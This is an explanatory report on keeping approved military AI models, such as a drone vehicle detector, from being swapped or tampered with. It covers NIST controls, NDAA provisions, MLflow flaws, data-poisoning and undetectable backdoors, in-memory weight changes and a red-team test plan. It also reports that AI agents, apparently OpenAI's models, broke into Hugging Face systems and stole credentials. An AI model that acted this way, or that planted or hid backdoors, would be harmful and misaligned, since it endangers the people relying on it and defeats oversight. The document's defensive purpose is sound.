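A control is a standard security measure, such as limiting who can change a file. The guide's tables show whether each control is a priority for the infrastructure layer, for models, or for both. The tables list the controls only by name, and the definitions are in a catalog from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The catalog leaves details such as the timing of checks to each organization.

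| Control | What it would require for the detector | Infrastructure | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity checks, SI-7(1) | Check at set times that files have not changed | No | Yes |
| Cryptographic protection, SI-7(6) | Use cryptography to detect unauthorized changes | Yes | No |
| Integrity verification, SI-7(12) | Verify chosen user-installed software before it runs | Yes | No |
| Code authentication, SI-7(15) | Use cryptography to authenticate chosen software before installation | No | Yes |
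| Prevent automatic execution, SC-18(4) | Stop code that arrives from elsewhere from running by itself | No | Yes |
| Dual authorization, CM-5(4) | Require two people to approve a change | Yes | Yes |
| Provenance, SR-4 | Record the model's origin and history | No | Yes |
| Signed components, CM-14 | Refuse software without a recognized signature | Not listed | Not listed |

The guide lists integrity checks for models but cryptographic protection only for infrastructure. A non-cryptographic checksum would reveal a damaged copy of version 7, but an attacker could easily make a different file with the same checksum. A program that followed only the models column might therefore choose a check that doesn't detect deliberate tampering.

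Two other parts of the guide partly make up for the missing "signed components" control. A model can inherit protection from its infrastructure, such as a storage service that verifies every file it holds. The guide also lists code authentication for models, which under NIST's definition can include checking digital signatures. Someone could argue that weights are not code, especially those in a safetensors file, but a program can prevent this by stating that code authentication covers every file in the model artifact.

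NIST uses "mobile code" for programs that arrive from another computer and run without the user deliberately installing them. A pickle that runs instructions during loading fits this description well, so the control on automatic execution would support a rule that testers may open model files only with weights-only loading or in a sandbox.

Dual authorization could protect the registry's "production" alias. In MLflow, anyone with edit rights can move the alias without a second person's approval, so a program would have to build that requirement into its own software.

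The guide also divides its controls by stage. It lists the integrity controls and dual authorization under development, and provenance under design and acquisition. The table for deployment and use includes none of these, although that is when the model travels to the aircraft on removable media. That table does include restrictions on who can make changes, protection for media in transit, and the control on automatic execution.

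Because of this omission, a program office cannot rely on the deployment table alone. Fielded aircraft may still have integrity checks, because the department describes its tables as a starting point and requires its organizations to use a broader standard list of controls.

Two of the controls appear to conflict. The guide advises keeping previous configurations, which a unit would need to return to version 6. For models, it also lists removing previous software versions after an update, which stops an attacker from exploiting an old flaw. A program could satisfy both by keeping version 6 in the registry and deleting it from the aircraft, but a disconnected unit would then have no older version to restore.

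### The eight-nation guidance

Cybersecurity agencies gave a more direct answer in March 2026, in guidance that Australia produced with Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the US National Security Agency. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre published a copy titled *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*. The agencies recommend a registry of "specific model versions that have been verified, tested, and approved for use" and advise organizations to verify and test each new version before approving it.

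Under this advice, a retrained version 8 clearly needs its own test. It is less clear whether the 8-bit detector does, because the agencies do not say whether converting a model creates a new version. The cautious reading is that it does, since conversion changes the weights.

The agencies also recommend compressing models as a defense. An attacker can hide pieces of malicious code among a model's weights, and compression may disrupt them, though it often reduces the model's performance somewhat. Compressing an approved model changes it, so it may need testing again. A program should therefore compress the model before the main tests.

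Testing the converted detector against the original introduces another risk. The agencies warn that a comparison with compromised reference data is invalid. If someone has altered the original model's saved detections, testers could accept a bad conversion or reject a good one. The program should protect those detections as carefully as the model.

The agencies prefer file formats that hold only weights or a fixed graph of operations, and they recommend safe loading settings. They state that these methods rarely have significant downsides. This is too optimistic for object detectors, though it may be true for most models. In the PickleBall tests, weights-only loading opened none of the 63 YOLO detectors, so a drone program may have to convert its old files before it can follow the advice.

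The agencies also advise organizations to require an AI bill of materials, or equivalent documents, from their suppliers. The US Army dropped a similar requirement in 2024, so the NSA has now endorsed a measure that another part of the same department found impractical. The guidance is general, lets each organization decide which measures to put first, and does not oblige the Army to change its position.

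### What Congress ordered

Congress has since made some of this a legal requirement through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets policy for the department. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), enacted on December 18, 2025, requires a department-wide policy for the cybersecurity of AI systems and the models they use. The policy must address model tampering, supply chain attacks and "model serialization attacks," which include hostile code in saved model files. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring that protect systems from unauthorized manipulation.

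Section 1512 leaves the methods to the department. It does not mention registries, signatures or file formats, and it does not define an approved model. A policy could comply with the law without specifying whether a converted file needs a new test.

The department had 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to develop and implement the policy. Section 1512 also required a review of the department's existing practices and a report to the House and Senate armed services committees by August 31, 2026. The report was to identify security gaps, assess the risks of authorized and unauthorized AI software, and recommend improvements.

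Neither the policy nor the report appears to be public as of early December 2026. About three weeks before the August deadline, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, described the report as still to come. The law does not require the department to publish either document, so it could have met the deadlines by issuing the policy internally and sending the report only to the committees.

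The department completed a related document on the day the report was due. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" on August 31, and it took effect on September 8 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Writing software with AI is a different subject from protecting stored models, and there is no public sign that the guidance was meant to satisfy section 1512.

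U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework for AI that the department acquires. The framework explicitly covers model weights, along with source code, training data and the software used to evaluate a model. It must address tampering, insider threats and poisoned data, and would apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host such systems. In the example, that would include the contractor that trained the detector and any company that ran the registry under a government contract.

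Section 1513 could have more effect than the advisory guides, because it requires the department to put the framework's practices into its contracting rules. Security requirements must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering could cause. The framework must give priority to the most capable AI systems, and a vehicle detector with a few million weights is unlikely to be one of them. The department must also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

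Congress set no deadline for the framework and required only a progress update within 180 days, also by June 16, 2026. Readers who rely on summaries may confuse sections 1512 and 1513. For example, the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) attributes to section 1512 some requirements that are in section 1513, including those on counterfeit parts and data poisoning.

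Section 1533 of the act may come closest to settling what an approval should cover. It gave the department until June 2026 to set up a team for assessing AI models, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). By June 2027 the team must complete a framework with performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements. The department must then assess its major AI systems by 2028, according to the summary in U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*. The framework would be a natural place to state when a changed model needs retesting, although the law does not specifically require this.

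### Contractor certification after the July suspension

Section 1513 requires the department to build on existing programs, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Under CMMC, defense contractors must put specific security measures in place, with stricter levels for more sensitive work. The program's second phase would have required many contractors to pass an assessment by an independent company, starting November 10, 2026.

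The Pentagon suspended phase 2 of its CMMC cybersecurity requirements in July. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that government research had suggested the phase would drive many businesses out of defense work. A task force had 60 days to review the whole program and recommend changes.

The underlying security duties remain. Alspach (2026) reports in *CMMC* that the first phase is still in effect, so the department can require contractors to assess themselves at the program's first two levels. The department also still enforces NIST SP 800-171, a standard for protecting sensitive unclassified information on contractors' computers. During the pause, it uses self-assessments and government-led evaluations.

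SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that in September the department was reviewing more than 1,100 industry responses. More than half of the respondents supported the pause. Davies said the program should be more dynamic and depend less on assessments made at one point in time. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that by late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. There is no public sign that the department has since restored the requirement for independent assessments.

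CMMC covers the security of the contractor's computers and does not approve models, so a certified contractor could still deliver a detector that misses trucks or contains a backdoor. However, an intruder could use those computers to alter version 7 before the contractor signs it. During the pause, a program office may have only the contractor's own assessment of how well it has protected them. An office that wants more assurance could ask in the contract for an inspection of the computers used for training and signing.

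### The 2027 defense bill

The next defense authorization act may add to these rules. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October 2026, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, an undated summary of the related spending bill, still refers to the act by its Senate bill number, S. 4784. There is no public sign that a final version had become law by early December.

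An early subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee includes two relevant headings. One is a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which could help programs learn of a flaw in a model they share. The other is an "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework," section 1512 of the draft, which is a different provision from section 1512 of the 2026 act. It is unclear from the headings whether faster deployment would mean fewer tests for a changed model, and either provision could change or be dropped before the final vote.

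## How an approved model could be swapped, and which checks would notice

Approving version 7 of the vehicle detector protects troops only if the aircraft runs version 7. For a substitution to succeed, four things must be true:

1. Someone can change which file the registry supplies.
2. The loader does not compare that file with the approved one.
3. The replacement passes any test that comes later.
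4. It does harm before anyone notices.

A program can stop the attack by preventing any one of these conditions, but a single intruder may be able to meet several at once. For example, someone who controls the registry's server could replace the file, edit the digest stored beside it and delete the log entry. The defenses therefore work best on separate computers with separate administrators.

### Flaws in registry software

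Staff with the right permissions can move an alias or overwrite a file. Flaws in registry software can let unauthorized people do the same, and MLflow had several such flaws in 2026.

OSV's *CVE-2026-2651* (2026), an entry in an open database of software flaws, describes the flaw closest to model substitution. MLflow failed to check permissions on the part of its server that handles large uploads, so one user could overwrite another user's files. The attacker needed only an ordinary account, though someone else had to take some action, presumably loading the altered model. The flaw affected servers that hold storage credentials for their users, a setup that a defense program might well have chosen as the safer option.

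Three other entries, Averlon's *CVE-2026-2611*, OSV's *CVE-2026-2614* (2026) and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-94* (2026), describe different kinds of mistake:

| Flaw | What it allowed | Severity out of 10 | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-2651 | A user could overwrite other users' files | 9.0 | Release 3.10.0, but the entry also lists 3.10.1 as affected |
| CVE-2026-2611 | A malicious web page could run commands on a user's computer | 9.6 | Release 3.10.0 |
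| CVE-2026-2614 | An outsider with no account could read files on the server | 7.5 | Release 3.10.0 |
| PYSEC-2026-94 | A user could download model files without permission | 4.3 | A release after 3.10.1 |

Only the overwriting flaw lets an attacker change a stored model directly. The others could help an attacker prepare, by exposing a password or a copy of the detector to study. Safety's *PyPI* (2026), a security company's listing, describes another flaw that let any logged-in user see every model version and its storage address. An intruder could use those addresses to find the file to replace.

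The entry for the overwriting flaw is inconsistent about which release is safe, so a server left at 3.10.0 could still be exposed. AhnLab's *MLflow Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-64849)* describes a later flaw, in releases 3.14.0 and earlier, that lets an attacker make the server send requests to addresses the attacker chooses, including internal ones. This could matter on a closed network, where other services may trust any request from the registry. A defense program that runs MLflow would want a release newer than 3.14.0, and it could try the overwriting attack on a test installation to check that the overwriting fix works.

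A severity score measures how much damage a flaw could do, not whether anyone has exploited it. Exposure also depends on where the software came from. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-2651*, for example, states that no Red Hat product includes the affected releases. Nobody outside the armed forces knows which of their registries use MLflow. The flaws are good evidence that widely used registry software can lack basic permission checks, but they do not show that any particular military registry lacks them.

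### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

An intruder can also get the necessary access by stealing credentials. In July 2026 a group of AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that its services used, and spread into several internal clusters over a weekend. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) also reports the theft of cloud credentials. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) reports that OpenAI revealed on July 21 that its own models were involved.

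There is no public sign that the intruder altered any model files. Hugging Face wrote that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or hosted applications. It made a stronger claim about its own container images and software packages, which it said it had "verified clean". A company can compare its own packages with its own builds, but confirming that millions of models still match what strangers uploaded would be much harder.

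The account also changed after the first statement. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a technical report on July 27 added findings about internal access and customers' content, and that Hugging Face later corrected its description of the datasets and the length of the attack.

Hugging Face revoked the affected credentials and advised users to replace their own access tokens. A thief with a stolen token that permits uploads could publish a model under the victim's name without exploiting any software flaw. A defense contractor that started from a public model could compare the digest of its saved copy with the digest of the file now on the site. If the digests differ, someone has changed the file since the contractor downloaded it, though perhaps for a good reason.

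The breach took place on a commercial platform connected to the internet. A classified registry would be harder to reach, but contractors' computers are often online, and files from them eventually cross into classified networks. In *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (DiMolfetta, 2026), former officials and security experts said that old systems, contractors and agencies' own use of AI could open similar paths into government networks.

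The evidence that someone could change what a registry supplies is strong for commercial software but indirect for military registries. Locking storage, installing software updates promptly and requiring a second person to approve every alias change would make such tampering harder. None of these measures would stop a trusted administrator who can turn them off, so the loader needs its own check.

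### A loader that does not compare

Nguyen and colleagues found that code in public software projects rarely checks a model before loading it. Little is public about the loaders on military aircraft. But the Department of Defense's lists of approval evidence do not include a digest, so even a program with a working check could have no independent value to compare the file with.

The comparison also has to happen before conversion. Suppose an intruder replaces version 7 in the registry and the conversion machine does not check it. The machine will convert the replacement, sign the result and send it to the aircraft. The aircraft's loader will then accept the file, because its signature is valid and it matches its manifest.

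If the loader computes a file's digest and then opens the file again by name, someone could swap the file in the short time between the two steps, and even a correct check would not detect the change. The loader can prevent this by reading the file into memory once, computing the digest of those bytes, and building the model from the same bytes.

This is the easiest of the four conditions to prevent. A computer can calculate the digest of a 9.2-megabyte detector in well under a second, and the check works equally well however carefully the replacement was designed.

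### Backdoors that pass the tests

Testing can catch a swapped model only if someone repeats it after approval. A crude replacement would probably fail the repeated test, so an adversary would prefer one that behaves normally almost all the time.

To plant a backdoor through the training data, an attacker adds a trigger, such as a painted pattern, to some of the images and changes their labels. For the vehicle detector, the attacker might paste the pattern onto the roofs of a few hundred trucks and delete the rectangles that label them. Training rewards the model for matching the labels, so it learns to find ordinary trucks and ignore trucks with the pattern. Chan and colleagues demonstrated this kind of disappearance, among other attacks on object detectors, in *BadDet* (2022).

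Ordinary tests seldom contain the trigger. If one truck in 10,000 happened to carry a similar pattern, a test video with 2,000 trucks would have about an 18% chance of including one. Even if it did, the model would miss only one more truck than usual. A good detector that already misses 100 of the 2,000 would give testers little reason to look closely at that one.

Retraining may not remove a backdoor either. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg planted one in a detector for US street signs, then retrained the model for a different task. The trigger still reduced the retrained model's accuracy by an average of 25%. This weakens the case for the Army's plan to make commercial models safe by testing and retraining them in its own environment, though retraining may work better against other backdoors.

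Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that no practical test can find certain backdoors. One of their constructions applies to any classifier, a model that assigns each input to a category. The attacker adds a hidden signature check, and can then make small changes to an input that encode a message and a signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. On every other input, it behaves like the original.

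Nobody without the private key can make a valid signature, so a tester who can only run the model cannot find an input that reveals the backdoor. For every efficient test T, the theorem states:

```
|Pr[T accepts the original] − Pr[T accepts the backdoored model]| is negligible
```

"Negligible" means that the difference shrinks extremely fast as the attacker uses longer keys. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which most cryptographers believe, and that the tester sees only the model's answers. Someone who examined the model's structure might notice the extra arithmetic.

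Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that stay hidden from a tester who can read all the weights and the training data. This result is much narrower and applies to simple models in which developers draw most of the weights at random and train only the last layer. The attacker draws those random weights from a distribution with a secret pattern, and the proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard enough to keep the pattern hidden. Modern vehicle detectors learn the weights in all their layers, so the theorem does not show that an attacker could hide a backdoor in such a detector from an expert who has the full file.

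A substitution can still be detected despite the theorem, which concerns a tester who has to judge a model by itself. A program that has recorded the digest of the approved model can compare it with the digest of the current file, and a backdoored replacement will not match.

### How well detection works

Backdoor detection has worked better in experiments than the theorem might suggest, because the attackers in those experiments do not use cryptography. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) tested a detector that reads a language model's internal activity while the model runs. Given one prompt that set off the backdoor and one that did not, the detector ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time. The researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, and they cautioned that hidden behavior that arises naturally might be harder to find.

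*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), a paper by Microsoft researchers, describes a scanner that tries to find triggers without knowing them in advance. It looks for poisoned training text that a language model has memorized. In the simpler of the paper's two main tests, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear them all about 5% of the time.

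Neither result applies directly to drone video. The Microsoft method relies on a model that can repeat its training text, but a vehicle detector outputs only rectangles, labels and scores. A program could commission its own trial with detectors like the one it plans to buy, but a good result would apply only to the types of backdoor the trial included.

Some recent backdoors also exploit test conditions. In November 2026 the security company CertiK demonstrated one that activates only on specific hardware, according to The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026). It uses small differences in how chips round numbers to make an AI agent call software tools. The vehicle detector has no tools to call, but an attacker might use the same differences to make it miss trucks when it runs on the aircraft's chip but not on a laptop. Testing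 the converted file on the onboard chip would expose such a backdoor, unless it also needed a trigger in the video.

A backdoor can also be very small. At a November 2026 conference of OWASP (2026), a nonprofit that works on software security, speakers described adding 136 kilobytes of new weights between two layers of an 8-billion-weight Cisco language model. An added layer changes the model's structure. The vehicle detector's structure is stored in a short separate file, so an engineer could look for an added layer by comparing the lists of layers in versions 7 and 8. A backdoor that only changes existing weights would not change that list.

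A skillfully made replacement model would probably pass a routine test, and no detection method has been shown to reliably find an unfamiliar backdoor in an object detector.

### How long a bad model could go unnoticed

A drone operator's screen shows only the trucks that the model detects, so a backdoor that hides vehicles might cause harm on the first mission without raising suspicion. If someone swapped in an older model that is slightly worse in snow, it could remain in use all winter.

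The Hugging Face breach gives some idea of how long detection takes at technology companies. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days, with the help of AI that sorted its security alerts. OpenAI took longer to understand what its own models had done. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI realized only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face's public statement, that the breach was part of an incident it was already investigating. Both companies had logs full of unusual activity, but a replaced model might produce none.

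Programs can shorten this period by replaying missions. The aircraft records the video and the model's exact scores. After landing, a laboratory runs the approved file on the same video with the same type of chip and software. If the software is set up to give repeatable results, the scores should match exactly. A mismatch means the aircraft ran something other than the approved file, or its settings or hardware had a fault.

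Replaying the recorded mission video through the approved model would expose even a backdoor with a secret trigger. If an enemy used the trigger during the mission, the recording would include it, and the approved model would find the trucks that the replacement ignored. But the comparison comes too late for that mission, and it depends on a trustworthy recording. It would also fail if the approved model already had the backdoor when it passed its tests, because both models would miss the same trucks.

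During the mission, the best protection is another source of information, such as a radar, a second drone or a person watching part of the raw video, that could reveal vehicles the detector missed. If commanders treat an empty screen as proof that a road is clear, even a brief model swap could be deadly.

### Changing the model after it has loaded

An aircraft can run altered weights even if all the file checks succeed, because the loader copies the weights into memory and the chip uses that copy. A component with enough privileges can change the model in memory after the normal checks have finished. In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium published research on this weakness. It calls the result an "integrity gap", according to International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026).

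NVIDIA took part in the demonstration, according to *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026). The Taiwanese outlet Yam News (2026) reports that the researchers remotely changed a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan, and that they also made a model advise a patient with chest pain to stay home. Such an attack could take less than a minute, and users would see no sign of it. Eclypsium briefed the NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and two independent hardware experts endorsed the findings.

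The main dispute is over how an attacker would get the necessary privileges. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory protections block this route. Eclypsium answered that people who worry about AI models should not neglect the computers that run them. Eclypsium sells products that check hardware and low-level software, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but NVIDIA did not deny in its reply that the attack works where those memory protections are missing.

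A running model depends on many layers of software and hardware. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports that the easiest to attack is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers. An intruder who controlled the host machine on a drone could also erase rectangles from the screen or freeze the video. Changing the weights in memory is harder to notice, because the file on disk stays correct and the altered copy disappears when the computer restarts.

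Physical faults in memory can also change a model's weights. Osborne (2026) reports in *AI's hidden attack surface* that University of Toronto researchers cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping one bit in a graphics chip's memory. An operator would soon notice a detector that inaccurate. Making a detector miss only trucks with a certain pattern would require more precise control.

Several defenses address this case:

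- The computer can recompute the digest of the weights in memory at intervals. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a way to do this on the graphics chip itself, fast enough for models over 100 gigabytes. A small detector would need far less.
- A monitoring program can watch for changes to the weights. Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), in *Hands Off*, describe a sensor from their company, Stealthium, that links each task on the graphics chip to the code that started it. The part that detects changed weights is still under development.
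- Protected hardware can isolate the model from the rest of the computer. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that NVIDIA's version also needs a protected virtual machine on the main processor, which keeps out the host's administrators and other devices. These are features of data-center equipment, and a small drone may not have them.

An intruder who controls the operating system may be able to falsify the result of a check that runs under it, so the check should run on separate hardware if possible. Checking the weights may also miss some attacks. *CacheTrap* (2025) describes one on language models that leaves no trace in the weights or the inputs. Playing a short test video to the detector before each mission would at least test the whole system as it runs.

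### Five ways to change the drone's model

The cases below all start from the same plan, in which the aircraft should run the converted file made from version 7:

- **Changed file.** An intruder overwrites the weights in storage after approval.
- **Moved alias.** A contractor's engineer points "production" at version 8, which the contractor has signed but the government has not tested.
- **Old signed version.** Someone reinstalls version 6, which officials withdrew because it misses a new type of truck.
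- **Tampering before signing.** An intruder alters version 7 on the contractor's computer before anyone signs or tests it.
- **Change in memory.** An intruder alters the weights after the aircraft's loader has checked and loaded them.

In the table, "digest" means comparing the file's digest with a digest, stored outside the registry, of the one model that officials currently approve. "Signature" means checking that the contractor signed the file. The freshness rule is a signed, numbered list that names the current model.

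| Check | Changed file | Moved alias | Old signed version | Tampering before signing | Change in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Only if it adds code | No | No | Only if it adds code | No |
| Digest | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Only if repeated in memory |
| Signature | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Freshness rule | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Build record | Yes | No | No | Sometimes | No |
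| Behavioral test | If the change affects the test | If version 8 does worse | If the new truck is in the test | If the trigger is in the test | Only if run on the aircraft after the change |

The digest check works best, but only because it is strictly defined. A loader that accepts the digest of any model that has ever passed will accept version 6, and one that takes the digest from the registry's "production" entry will accept version 8. The freshness rule lets the aircraft identify which approved digest is current, so the two checks should be used together. Requiring a second signature from the government testers would also stop version 8, which is untested.

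Tampering before signing is the hardest case for the checks in the table. It is not strictly a substitution, because officials test and approve the altered file itself. A build record reveals the tampering only if the intruder altered the file after the training cluster recorded its digest. A program can reduce the risk by inspecting the contractor's computers, rerunning the training on a government machine and searching for backdoors, all of which cost more than comparing digests. An adversary who finds the registry well defended would have good reason to attack the contractor instead.

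### Testing the defenses with a harmless model

A defense program can test its checks by trying to swap an approved model itself. The test team needs written permission from the program manager, the authorizing official, and the owners of the registry and network. The team should use a grounded aircraft or a laboratory copy of the aircraft's computer, with weapons and live mission data disconnected.

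The team would first prepare a marked model. It could take the approved detector, change one weight by an amount too small to affect any detection, and add a visible label such as "TEST" to every rectangle. The file would contain no hostile code. Its digest would differ from the approved one, and nobody could mistake its output for real results. The trial could then run as follows:

1. Load the approved model and confirm that it works, so that a later refusal means something.
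2. Try to place the marked model in the registry with the rights of each kind of user, from a contractor's engineer to an administrator.
3. Move the alias in a test copy of the registry, and offer the aircraft an old signed version.
4. Sign a marked model with a test key that the loader should not trust.
5. Replace the weights in memory with marked ones, if the laboratory can do this safely.
6. Remove every marked file and confirm by digest that the approved model is back.

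At each step, the team should record whether the system refused the model, which alert appeared, and how long the staff took to respond. A refusal with no alert is only a partial success, because an intruder could keep trying. The team should also check whether investigators can tell from the logs who made each change.

If the loader refuses the marked model in all 20 attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence and assuming independent attempts. The team would probably learn more by varying the attempts than by repeating the same one.

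The marked model tests only the integrity checks. To test the search for backdoors, a separate group could train several detectors in an isolated laboratory, build a harmless trigger into some of them, and ask the testers to pick those out without knowing how many there are. These models should never enter the registry. The program office could use the result to judge how much to trust its behavioral tests, at least against the kinds of trigger the group thought of.

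The Department of Defense already has a suitable framework in a 2018 memorandum from its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which calls for two kinds of cyber test. In a cooperative assessment, testers work with the program to find weaknesses. In an adversarial assessment, a certified team imitates an enemy while a military unit tries to carry out its mission. Checking the registry's permissions fits the cooperative assessment, and the marked model could be part of the adversarial one.

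The memorandum covers systems in general and does not prescribe a test of model substitution. There is no public sign that the office has reported on one. Its public annual reports describe cyber testing in broad terms, and detailed weaknesses usually go into classified or restricted documents, so a test could have happened without public notice. The office has fewer people to oversee such work than it once did. In May 2025 the defense secretary ordered its staff reduced to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader.

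DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency, started a program called SABER in 2025 to build a team that can attack AI-enabled battlefield systems in realistic tests. The program's public description concerns attacks on AI in general, and the work may or may not include model registries.

There is no publicly known case of a model being swapped in a military registry. Armed forces would have strong reasons to keep a swap secret, and a program that does not compare digests might never detect one. The public record therefore cannot show whether such attacks are rare or unreported.
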